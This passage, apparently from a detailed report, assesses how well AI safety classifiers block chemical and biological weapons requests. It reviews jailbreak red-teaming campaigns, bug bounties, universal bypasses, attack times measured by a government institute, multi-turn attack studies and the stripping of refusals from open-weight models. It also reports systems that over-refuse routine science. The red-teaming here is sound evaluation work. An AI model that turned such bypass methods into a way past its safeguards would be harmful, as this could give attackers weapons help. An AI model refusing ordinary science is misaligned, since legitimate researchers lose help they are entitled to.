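A second test in the same paper shows how much the results depend on the choice of attacks. The researchers replayed a random tenth of the prompts from their human red-teaming campaign against several versions of the system, this time with a 50 per cent threshold. Even the helpful-only model gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only about 16 per cent of them, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Refusal training reduced the figure to about 14 per cent, an input classifier to 2 per cent,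 and input and output classifiers together to 0.5 per cent. The 0.5 and 4.4 per cent figures do not show how much better one set of classifiers was than the other, because the attacks, thresholds and prohibited topics all differed.

### The May 2025 release candidate

Anthropic published results for biology when it first deployed its classifiers. The results are for the release candidate, the version the company was preparing to deploy with Claude Opus 4.

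| Test set | Contents | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT | Expert-level virology questions | 72.3% |
| Internal uplift trial | Material from a company trial on planning an attack | 100% |
| Disguised questions | 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Stored bug-bounty attacks | Outside testers' attacks on an early version of the classifiers | 98.3% (earlier system: 93.1%) |

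The first three rows measure coverage, and the last two measure robustness. In the first four rows, an item counts as blocked if the system stops either the prompt or the answer sampled from the model. The company does not explicitly state the rule for the last row.

Researchers designed the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure what AI models know, and developers have also used them to test classifiers. VCT is the harder of the two. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1 per cent on VCT questions in their own specialities. Epoch AI also finds that models now approach a perfect score on WMDP, so a model will usually answer a WMDP question correctly if the classifier lets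 it through.

Anthropic deliberately lets some of these questions through. Both tests omit the most dangerous material because publishing it would have been a hazard. WMDP is explicitly a proxy, made of questions that resemble or lie close to hazardous knowledge, and VCT excludes some clearly hazardous information. Anthropic says that neither test contains the questions most directly related to its threat model, so it does not expect to block every question in them. A classifier that blocked them all would probably also block a good deal of legitimate virology. The 100 per cent result on the internal trial is more relevant, but outsiders cannot inspect the set used, and its size is not given with the published figure.

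A classifier that scores higher on VCT than on WMDP may be reacting partly to how advanced the science is, and not only to how dangerous it is. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of this in their chemical-weapons classifiers, which wrongly blocked 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in a general exam-style test but 26 per cent of those in a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones did not understand the science well enough to distinguish advanced questions from dangerous ones.

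An outside test of whole systems found a related problem. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, from the biology software company LatchBio, summarises BiosecBench-Refusal, a set of questions the company put to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. All four developers' systems tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than red-team questions with a hidden biosecurity risk. LatchBio could not tell whether a classifier, the model's refusal training or some other safeguard caused each refusal, so the result is weak evidence about any one classifier. Even so, a high block rate should not be taken as proof that a system judges risk well.

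A classifier can block nearly all disguised questions and still have a universal bypass, meaning a single disguise that works on every question. For its test, Anthropic had a biology expert write 25 questions of the kind it expects an attacker to ask, then generated many disguised versions of each and removed those too complicated for a helpful-only model to answer. A block rate of 99.7 per cent leaves about 30 of the 10,000 versions (an average of 400 per question) unblocked. These could come from 30 different disguises that each unlocked one question, but they could also include a universal bypass, which would account for only 25 of them.

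For the bug-bounty set, Anthropic kept only attacks whose answers had reached the 50 per cent overlap threshold. The share that got through fell from 6.9 per cent with the earlier system to 1.7 per cent with the release candidate. Part of this drop may come from how the set was built. People wrote the attacks against an early version of the classifiers, so many exploit weaknesses particular to that version and few target weaknesses that only the release candidate has.

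### Results from 2026

Anthropic published the next set of results in January 2026, alongside the redesign. Cunningham and colleagues assembled about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming on CBRN topics, all from testers whose work had never been used to train a classifier. They also set every classifier to refuse 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, which made the comparison much fairer.

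The best probe, which drew on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, let about 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeed. It did better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as well as the second-stage one. When the researchers combined the probe with the second-stage classifier, they chose the weighting by its performance on this same set, which slightly inflates the combined result. Equal weights did nearly as well, however.

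Two other choices limit what can be concluded from the 1.4 per cent figure. The team cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about very long conversations. The team also counted an attack as stopped if the classifier reacted at any point in the answer, even if the user would already have read something harmful. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate the attack success rate.

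Sharma and colleagues had measured that second effect, late blocking, for the 2025 classifiers. On 10,000 complete answers, the system blocked 96.7 per cent of attempts. The researchers then cut each answer at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it in live use, and found that 117 of the shortened answers were already harmful. Late blocking therefore affected about 1.2 per cent of all attempts, equal to more than a third of the 3.3 per cent that the system failed to block at all.

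When Anthropic presented the new design to a general audience, it still quoted the fall from 86 to 4.4 per cent as the result for its first generation of classifiers, without mentioning that the test covered only chemical weapons. The May 2025 figures deserve more weight for biology, despite their age.

Later announcements include less data comparable with these results. After retraining the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, Anthropic reported that it was sending about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to the less capable model. Anthropic also said it had verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no block rate for either. Ideally, a developer that narrows a classifier this much should publish the classifier's coverage before and after the change, because the drop is an improvement only if the classifier still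 blocks the dangerous requests.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult requests drawn from real use and human red-teaming. OpenAI reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. The comparison covers many kinds of harm and evaluates the model's responses, so it is not a test of the biology classifier.

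### Why fixed sets overstate durability

Everyone involved in a fixed test knows the attacks in advance, and the attacks do not change when they are blocked. A real attacker who meets a refusal can try something else, and even one who learns nothing from refusals can succeed by repeated attempts. The May 2025 system failed to block 0.3 per cent of disguised questions. If each new attempt had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 231 attempts. At 1.7 per cent, the figure for the stored bug-bounty attacks, it would take about 41. One success is far from a universal bypass, but it shows the attacker which approach to develop further.

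Adaptive attackers do far better than results on fixed sets suggest. In the February 2025 demonstration, four participants got through all eight questions within a week.

Holding some attacks out of training helps only partly, because the held-out attacks still use techniques somebody had already thought of. Developers also adjust their systems to do well on their own tests. In the 2025 work, Sharma and colleagues set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks in their dataset as possible while staying under a limit on false positives. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can produce classifiers that fit a limited set of cases, and they recommend adding regular human red-teaming.

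The attacks in a fixed set may also be unusually easy to spot. Sharma and colleagues were surprised to find that output classifiers did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. One explanation they give is that many of the unfamiliar attacks damaged the model's answers, and damaged answers look more suspicious. If so, the set underrepresents attacks that leave the model's ability intact, which are the ones that matter most for a novice.

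A test of the classifier alone can also miss faults in the system around it. During one human red-teaming campaign, a software error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked correctly, so an offline test would have recorded a block.

A block rate cannot be used to calculate how long people will take to bypass a classifier, or how long they will take to find the next bypass, because both depend on how quickly they can invent attacks that are not in the test set.

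### What the tests are good for

Fixed sets are much better at comparing two versions of a classifier. Both versions face the same attacks, so if the developer also holds the false positive rate constant, any difference in their results is fairly easy to interpret. Sharma and colleagues used this approach to show that robustness improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more varied disguises in that data. Cunningham and colleagues used it to choose between dozens of small design options, such as how many tokens a probe should average over, which were too many for human testers to repeat their work on each one.

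Fixed test sets can also catch regressions, where a new version reopens a weakness that an older one had closed. Sharma and colleagues recommend separate tests for this, because a system can improve overall while becoming much more vulnerable to one type of attack. For example, a test set might contain 100 attacks for each of 100 techniques. If the old version misses two attacks from each technique, and the new version misses all 100 attacks from one technique but blocks the rest, the overall block rate rises from 98 to 99 per cent.

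A developer that breaks its results down by technique will see this before release. It can also add each newly reported bypass to the set and check that every later version blocks it.

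## Paid red-teaming campaigns and public challenges

A person who studies each refusal and tries something else is a more realistic opponent than a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its safeguards in this way since 2024. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced a bounty program for universal bypasses, which has been hosted by HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms. Most of the public evidence comes from three campaigns: a private test of a prototype in 2024, an open challenge in February 2025, and tests of the production system that Anthropic described in January 2026. Participants in all three had much the same task. They received a list of prohibited questions and tried to get a guarded model to answer all of them in enough detail to pass.

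### The 2024 prototype

Anthropic received 800 applications for the first campaign and invited 405 people, chosen for their experience, availability and ethical judgment. They included academics, contractors with long experience testing language models, and some keen newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months, the participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about CBRN weapons.

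An answer passed if it earned at least half the rubric score of an average answer from a helpful-only model. The company offered up to $15,000 per report, scaled by the number of questions the report answered, and paid $95,000 in total. It also told participants how the defences were built. For most of the campaign, they could submit a bypass, learn which of their answers had passed, and try once more.

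None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. Even these results may overstate the attackers' success, because the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than defeating the classifiers. One report looked universal at first, but it depended on the software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

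The researchers estimated the effort from usage logs. They divided each participant's log into blocks of time and counted every block that contained any activity:

hours = length of a block × number of blocks with activity

Sharma and colleagues then calibrated the totals against a survey of participants' self-reported hours, which paid $50 a response. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually says "over 3,000 hours", which matches the bottom of that range. The researchers warn that participants may have overstated their hours, which would inflate the estimate. The mean is only about 26 hours per active participant, so the total contains many fairly short searches and probably few long ones.

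Sharma and colleagues also used the best participant's score in a simple model of a long weapons project. At each step, the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer and otherwise gets partial information. If partial information were never enough, the chance of completing N steps would be

P(N) = 0.6^N

which is about 0.6 per cent for ten steps and roughly one in 4.5 million for thirty. The researchers offer the model only as an illustration, and it should carry little weight. It assumes that steps are independent and equally difficult, but in the campaign itself only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. An attacker whose project depended mainly on the easier kind would do far better than the model predicts.

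The prototype's main fault was that it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it. The campaign showed that a very strict classifier can resist a determined group of volunteers for two months, but not whether a classifier lenient enough to release could do the same.

### The February 2025 challenge

Anthropic opened the second campaign to anyone. From 3 to 10 February 2025 it put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. An automated grader told participants whether each answer had passed. The pass mark varied by question, from 42 to 91 per cent of the average helpful-only score, according to scores Anthropic later published. Two days in, the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal bypass.

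No one passed every level in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, including rewards it chose to add for the two participants who had missed the announced prizes.

Anthropic reports 339 participants, about 3,700 hours of work and more than 300,000 chats, but it counts only people who passed at least one level as participants. In total, 13,960 people tried the challenge and spent an estimated 10,000 hours or more on it. The share who passed every level is 1.2 per cent of the smaller group, or 0.03 per cent of everyone. The smaller group is the better guide to what a capable attacker can do, since a typical visitor spent less than an hour. But it excludes anyone who worked hard and never passed the first level, and those failures are evidence that the classifiers work.

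Anthropic estimates that each of the four participants who passed all eight levels needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. They needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader on the sixth question alone. The average excludes everyone who failed, including anyone who would have succeeded in two weeks but ran out of time when the challenge closed, though people often quote it as the time a bypass takes. Counting everyone's hours, the 339 participants spent about 925 hours for each person who passed all eight levels. The 50-hour average is relevant to an attacker who is already among the best at this work, while 925 hours is closer to the expected effort for someone who doesn't know whether they have the talent.

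### How many of the four bypasses were universal

Anthropic's accounts of the result seem to conflict. Three days after the challenge, it reported one universal bypass, one borderline case and two that did not meet the contest's criteria. Its May 2025 safeguards report discussed all four under a heading about the effort of finding universal bypasses. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that participants in an earlier bounty had found one universal bypass. It must have meant this challenge, because the 2024 campaign produced none.

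The accounts agree on what happened but differ in what they count, so it is correct to report either one universal bypass, under the contest's rules, or four people who got every answer. All four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but only one used a strategy that the judges considered the same throughout. The borderline participant had to make substantial changes for some questions and supply parts of the last answer. The other two participants' methods did not carry over well enough from one question to the next.

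For the ASL-3 threat model, the strict count of universal bypasses slightly overstates how well the classifiers held up. An attacker with dozens of questions cares mainly about how much work each new answer takes, and someone with two or three overlapping methods might do nearly as well as someone with a single universal one. The borderline case is less worrying because a novice could not have supplied the missing parts of the answer. The 50-hour average covers all four participants, including those the strict count excludes, so it is not strictly the time to find a universal bypass.

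### The 2026 production system

Anthropic kept testing its classifiers between the public challenge and the 2026 redesign. It ran an invitation-only round on unreleased classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May, and four days later moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of the classifiers that red-teamers attacked under broadly similar rules. The last version is the production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and combines a probe with a separate classifier.

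Testers in this campaign made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours. No headcount has been published, unlike for the earlier campaigns. The testers again had eight CBRN questions and needed half the score of a helpful-only model on each. The maximum payment was $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of the eight questions at that standard. The testers found one, which took 30 hours. None found an attack that answered all eight.

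Anthropic summarises this as "no universal jailbreak", which depends on a demanding definition. Early in their paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal bypass as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The single high-risk attack arguably meets that definition, since it worked on six of the eight. The stricter test, which requires all eight, is reasonable for a bounty because it is clear and hard to dispute, but a method that works three times out of four might be enough for an attacker.

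The campaign was also fairly short, at 1,736 hours. In the February 2025 challenge, 3,700 hours of searching produced one universal bypass. If the production system were exactly as weak, and universal bypasses turned up at random at a constant hourly rate, there would still be a 63 per cent chance of finding none during the campaign. That chance falls to 15 per cent if all four people who passed every level of the February challenge count as successes. The new result is encouraging, but it is not enough by itself to establish that the production system is harder to break.

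Results for the previous version, the two-stage cascade, also call for caution. In 569,000 attempts, the bounty's participants found no attack that got it to answer all the questions about as fully as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal bypasses for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

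### Robustness beside refusals and cost

The table lists each version's results alongside the burden it placed on users and the company. The compute figures for the last four systems are relative to the last-generation pair of classifiers, which is set at 100. "High-risk finds" are per 100,000 attempts.

| System | Traffic refused | Compute cost | Universal bypasses found | High-risk finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
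| 2024 prototype | About 44% | High, no figure | None in about 4,720 hours | Not measured |
| Early 2025, chemistry only | 0.38 points above the unguarded model | 23.7% on top of the model | 1, plus 1 borderline, in about 3,700 hours | Not measured |
| Last generation | 0.073% | 100 | 4 in 695,000 attempts | 1.87 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 1 in 226,000 attempts | 0.88 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8 | None at full detail in 569,000 attempts, but outside experts found some | 0.88 |
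| 2026 production system | 0.050% | 3.5 | None in 198,000 attempts | 0.51 |

The second row combines two sources. Sharma and colleagues measured the refusals and compute use of an improved chemistry classifier, and Anthropic's 2026 account gives the same two measures for the generation tested in the public challenge. The share of traffic refused only approximates the false positive rate, since some refused requests will have been harmful.

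The largest drop in refusals came after the prototype, which would refuse about 440,000 of a million ordinary requests, compared with about 500 for the production system. Some of that difference comes from better training and some from a narrower target. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's original CBRN rules, the resulting classifier refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic, several times the increase they measured for the classifier that covered only chemical weapons.

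Compared with the last-generation system, the exchange classifier halved the rate of high-risk finds and refused less traffic, but used 50 per cent more compute. The cascade kept that robustness with less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's compute. The production system used about an eighth as much as the cascade, or roughly 1 per cent of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, which leaves room to respond to a bypass with a larger classifier. However, it refused slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier and the cascade did. Anthropic advertises an 87 per cent fall in refusals, which compares the production system with the 0.38 figure from early 2025. Compared with the last-generation system, the fall is about a third.

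The differences in the last column are based on very few discoveries. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the last-generation system, two in the exchange classifier, five in the cascade and one in the production system. If the production system had the same rate as the cascade, testers would find at most one in 198,000 attempts about 48 per cent of the time, so its apparent lead over the cascade could easily be luck. At the last-generation system's rate, the chance would be about 12 per cent. The evidence for progress since early 2025 is therefore moderate, but the evidence that the production system improves on the cascade is weak.

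Changes to the test also complicate the comparison. Before testing the two newest systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, revised the payments, and gave participants sample questions with their rubrics. The researchers found that the samples and rubrics improved the quality of submissions, so the newer systems may have faced better-prepared attackers. But it could also have been harder to get the systems to answer the new questions, and nobody outside the company can say which effect was larger.

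The 0.05 per cent figure does not describe Anthropic's strongest models now, because Claude Fable 5 restricts a wide range of dual-use biology questions, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* also reports. The refusal and discovery rates from these campaigns do not apply to that model.

### How Anthropic prices a bypass

In May 2025 the bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000, with more for bypasses that worked on more questions and produced better answers. Anthropic justified the maximum with a simple sum. If a skilled red-teamer needs about 50 hours to find a high-quality universal bypass, then

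$26,000 / 50 hours = $520 an hour

The figure of $520 an hour assumes 50 hours of work, which matches the average for the four winners of the public challenge. Like that average, it leaves out everyone who searches and finds nothing. At the challenge's rate of 925 hours per full solution, paying $26,000 for each would come to about $28 an hour across all the participants who passed at least one level. Anthropic actually paid them about $15 an hour, and the 2024 campaign paid about $20. A professional who can't be sure of success therefore has a much weaker incentive than $520 an hour suggests. For the very best, though, results from the last-generation system suggest a stronger one. The finders of the four universal bypasses in that test reported spending an average of 27 hours on each, so a payment of $25,000 would have been worth more than $900 an hour.

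Anthropic's maximum bounty rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 for the unreleased classifiers in early May 2025, and to $26,000 later that month. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a company help page dated 16 March, lists a maximum of $35,000, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 gave $45,000. Bonuses might explain the difference, but this is a guess.

For the two newest systems in the table, Anthropic also increased the rewards for universal bypasses and cut them for attacks that answered fewer questions. It introduced a multiplier of 1.05 for each additional answer with at least 75 per cent of the detail in the helpful-only model's answer. If the multipliers compound, eight such answers would raise the payment by about 48 per cent. The company now gives participants a free version of the model for testing, so they no longer use up credits. This removed an obstacle for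 serious testers and made it harder to use the programme to get free access to Claude.

By March 2026 the bounty's questions were all about biology, and its free test version used the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced live model. Both changes make the programme more relevant than the earlier campaigns, but its results are harder to see. Participants may say that they take part, but they need permission to describe the questions, the safeguards or any bypass they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Outsiders therefore learn only what the company chooses to publish. Since May 2025 the company has also accepted reports of universal bypasses that people find on social media and other public sites.

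Anthropic says it may raise the payments if it learns that other buyers pay more or if too few people take part. The number of participants is probably the more useful signal, because private sales are hard to detect.

In 2026 the company opened a separate bounty for bypasses in computer security. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a security researcher's blog, explains that the company grades a bypass partly by how easily others could discover it or turn it into a tool, and by how many capabilities it unlocks. It would be sensible for the biology bounty to consider ease of reuse too, because a bypass only its inventor can use is much less useful to a novice than one anybody can copy, and the number of questions answered does not distinguish between them.

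### What volunteers and preset questions leave out

People who join a bounty want money, recognition or a safer system, and they agree to report what they find. Anthropic selected the 2024 participants partly for ethical judgment. Someone who intends to use a bypass or sell it privately has good reason not to join. The participants also seem less skilled than the most capable attackers, since experts outside the bounty broke the two-stage cascade. Government institutes run timed tests of classifiers with their own specialists, which give a better idea of what a skilled team can do.

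Total hours are a poor measure of how deeply people searched. In the public challenge, 3,700 hours divided among 339 people is about 11 hours each, a third of the shortest time anyone took to pass all the levels. The 1,736 hours spent on the production system could include at most 34 searches of 50 hours, and the real number was presumably much smaller. The log method, which counts time in five-minute blocks, also mismeasures effort. A single message counts as five minutes, a script left running overnight can count as many hours, and an evening of planning away from the keyboard counts as nothing. The times given for individual discoveries are the participants' own estimates.

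The public challenge tested chemistry rather than biology, and the other two campaigns covered several kinds of weapon. The classifiers share a method, so a weakness in how they handle disguised text may well appear in both fields. Weaknesses in separating harmful from harmless science may not carry over, because each field has its own legitimate research close to the dangerous material. Anthropic cautions that a threat actor's questions might be easier to get answered than the test questions. The 2024 test questions themselves varied widely in difficulty, from four successful reports on one to more than 30 on another.

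Preset questions help participants by telling them what to ask, which a novice attacker would have to work out alone. But participants must get each question answered as written, whereas a real attacker can drop a question that the classifier blocks, approach the problem another way or look up the missing piece elsewhere. The tests also took place in a chat setting. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that robustness could differ in other settings, and this gap matters more than it did in 2024 because AI systems now carry out long tasks with tools.

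Participants in the public challenge had feedback from a grader, which a real attacker lacks. The 40 rounds of feedback on the sixth question suggest that some of the winners would have stopped too early without it. A trained biologist could judge many answers unaided, though, so the feedback gave participants much less of an advantage over an expert attacker. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week to give participants a fixed target. In live use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers and patch weaknesses as they appeared.

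The pass mark limits what the campaigns reveal about the quality of a bypass. Participants in the challenge moved on to the next question once an answer passed, and the 2024 bounty paid the full reward for answers with half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. The rubric scores therefore show how good an answer had to be to earn the reward, and are little guide to how good it could have become with more work. The bonus for answers with 75 per cent of the detail gives red-teamers a reason to continue, but it is small compared with the payment for a universal bypass that meets the pass mark.

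## How much skill a bypass takes, and what it gives a novice

Bounty participants range from keen newcomers to professionals, so it is hard to tell from their hours how much skill a bypass takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead records how long its own specialists take to find a universal bypass. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing on models released up to October 2025. The specialists found a universal bypass for every system they tested.

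### Ten minutes and seven hours

In its best-known comparison, AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. A specialist took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known bypass for the earlier system. The later system required a new bypass and over 7 hours of expert work, a difference AISI describes as roughly 40-fold.

The 10 minutes were spent looking up and applying somebody else's method, while the 7 hours were spent inventing one. If someone had published the new bypass and the developer had not yet patched it, an attacker might have needed only minutes on the later system too. The specialists might also have needed hours on the earlier system if no public bypass had worked on it. The 40-fold figure is a fair measure of how much more work an attacker faced at the later moment than at the earlier one, but a weaker measure of how much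 the safeguards had improved.

The ratio also rests on one result per system. If a search has the same chance of success in every hour, a single search that took 7 hours is consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with an average anywhere from about 2 to about 280 hours. Other tests also suggest that well-defended systems take several hours to bypass, so neither extreme is likely, but the ratio is still very imprecise. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) called attack time a rough metric and said that his team was working on better ones.

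AISI's seven hours is much less than the average of 50 hours for the winners of Anthropic's public challenge, or the 27 hours that red-teamers reported for each universal bypass of the company's previous generation of classifiers. The systems and criteria for success differ, so skill may not explain the whole gap. But AISI's team has done this work for two years with most of the leading developers, and Davies says the team has built more sophisticated attacks each time the defences improved. An attacker who could hire people this skilled might get through a well-defended system in about one working day. Account bans could lengthen that time, since AISI tests with the developers' permission and an attacker does not have it.

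In the two timed tests, AISI measured compliance, meaning how often the system answered requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. AISI warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because an answer can be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use. More generally, it reports that its universal bypasses extract prohibited information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that most bypasses make the model's answers worse. Both may be right, because Anthropic was describing whatever bypasses its testers found, while AISI's specialists look for ones that keep the answers accurate. If so, bypasses made by highly skilled attackers may worsen the answers only slightly.

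AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar bypass. This is a judgement, since AISI has published no timed test of novices. Few visitors to Anthropic's public challenge passed even one level, which offers some indirect support, but most spent too little time on it to show how far a patient novice could get. The expectation also does not apply to a system with a working public bypass.

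### Differences between developers and topics

The later system in AISI's comparison was among the best defended. The table adds two comparisons from the talk by Davies, who gave approximate times.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biology) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Developer, for recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
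| Topic, for the same model | 10 minutes (other harms) | 5 hours (biology) | 30 |

Each row compares a single pair that the testers picked as an illustration, so the ratios show that large gaps exist but not how common they are.

The gap between topics arises because some developers concentrate their strongest defences on a narrow set of biological requests. AISI adds that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend, since the developer can block more of it without hindering legitimate users. The gap also explains much of the contradictory publicity about bypasses, since a company can correctly report that its new model is very robust in the same week that users show it produces offensive text. A bypass for another kind of harm is therefore poor evidence about how robust a biological classifier is.

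Coverage can also be uneven within a single topic. AISI found that systems answered some malicious requests without any bypass. An attacker can exploit such a gap without AI skill, but needs luck or subject knowledge to ask the right question.

AISI found that basic, widely available bypasses still worked on some recent systems, while specialists needed many hours to bypass others. It attributes the difference mainly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences, and to which of its systems it gives the strongest ones. A company's name is therefore an unreliable guide to how hard a model is to bypass, because its flagship model may have classifiers that its other models lack.

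One might expect more capable models to resist manipulation better without extra safeguards. AISI checked this with data from a public attack competition that it ran with the company Gray Swan AI. It compared the models' resistance to a selection of the competition's attacks with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The result was

R² = 0.097

Differences in capability accounted for just under 10 per cent of the variation in robustness, a correlation of about 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match. Davies describes the trend as positive but not dramatic, and far smaller than the 40-fold change between the two timed tests. The attacks covered many kinds of harmful request, so the figure is not specific to biology.

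A more capable model can be easier to attack if its developer leaves the classifier unchanged, because the model may understand exchanges that the classifier cannot. A probe may be less affected than a separate small classifier, since it works from the main model's own activity. AISI's broader conclusion that investment matters more than capability is plausible, but it is based on observations of companies that differ in many ways, not on an experiment.

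### Open-weight models

All of these times assume the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it privately. AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals, and that the user can disable any separate classifier. Attack times for open-weight models were very short, similar to those for the less well-defended closed models. A written summary of Davies's talk puts the difference at 15-fold, but he gave no such number in the talk, so it deserves little weight.

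The developer also cannot patch a copy that someone has already downloaded. It can release a safer version, but the old one still works. The rollout stage of the exposure window therefore never ends, even if the detection stage is short.

Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* describes tests by the networking company Cisco in which attackers used only prompts against open-weight models. Success rates ranged from 25.86 per cent for a Google model to 92.78 per cent for one from Mistral, and conversations of several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. The tests were not specific to biology, and they probably understate what a determined attacker could do, since someone who has the weights does not have to rely on prompts.

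One possible defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. AISI cites early evidence that developers can remove certain harmful sources from the training data and still keep the model's harmless abilities, though it remains unclear how precisely this works in practice. If it does work, it would help even without the classifier, because the model would have less dangerous knowledge to reveal.

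A biological classifier can keep help out of reach only until open-weight models catch up with the guarded ones. Using external data from 2025, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by four to eight months in general capability. If the same gap held for biology, a classifier on a leading closed model would keep a given level of help out of reach for less than a year, even if nobody bypassed it. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and others can strengthen their defences. However, the estimate comes from general tests, and an open-weight model could match a closed one on those but still be weaker in virology.

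### Cisco's claim of five turns

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of three closed models, ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, within five conversational turns and obtained information about biological weapons. The article, which cites the Wall Street Journal for this, also reports that Cisco tested 15 models and had success rates between 8 and 88 per cent. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* repeats the five-turn claim without the percentages.

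The percentages match those in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study that Cisco had published in May. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in longer conversations. The success rate in the longer conversations ranged from 7.89 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30 per cent for one setting of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. These figures pool all kinds of harmful content, from profanity to murder, so the 88 per cent in The Next Web's headline is not a success rate for biological weapons. Most individual categories had about five attacks per model, which would be far too few for a reliable figure on any one subject.

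The study also provides little evidence about classifiers. Conley and Chang measured the underlying models' behaviour and caution that their results do not describe deployed products with content filters. A developer's own biological classifier might still have been running during some tests, but the design cannot separate its effect from that of refusal training.

Conley and Chang counted an attack as successful if Cisco's testing process had recorded that the attacker's objective was met. They used these existing yes-or-no labels, which are quite different from rubric scores, and did not judge the answers again. They advise readers to treat the success rates as dependent on that labelling, not as absolute rates of harm.

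The study shows how much an attacker can gain by adapting. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.19 per cent of single prompts succeeded, compared with 11.16 per cent of attacks in longer conversations. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74 and 24.68 per cent. The Amazon models had lower rates in longer conversations, so a model's rank on one test was a poor guide to its rank on the other. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its rate in longer conversations from 88.30 to 43.47 per cent. Each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success may be higher than these rates.

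The five-turn claim is harder to assess because neither news article gives the number of questions, the model versions, or a comparison with answers given without safeguards. Digital Trends describes the answers only as potentially dangerous.

The claim could be true without contradicting AISI's 7 hours. An attacker may need only a few messages to get one answer on a subject the classifier covers poorly, while a universal bypass has to work across the field. If the same approach did work on every question, 36 questions at five turns each would take 180 messages, which a person could send in a day or two. Cisco would then have found a quick universal bypass, a much more serious result than AISI's. To show this, Cisco would have to publish how many biological questions the method unlocked and how complete the answers were.

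### A trial with a finished bypass

When someone else supplies the bypass, the main question is how much it helps a novice. Anthropic tested this in a small trial reported in May 2025. The 24 participants had backgrounds in science or technology but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus.

Anthropic divided them into three equal groups:

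- The control group had only internet search tools.
- The helpful-only group could use a model without safeguards.
- The safeguarded group had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's bypass for them.

With the tool, members of the safeguarded group needed no skill with AI models. Staff with extensive biosecurity experience then graded the plans against a rubric written in advance.

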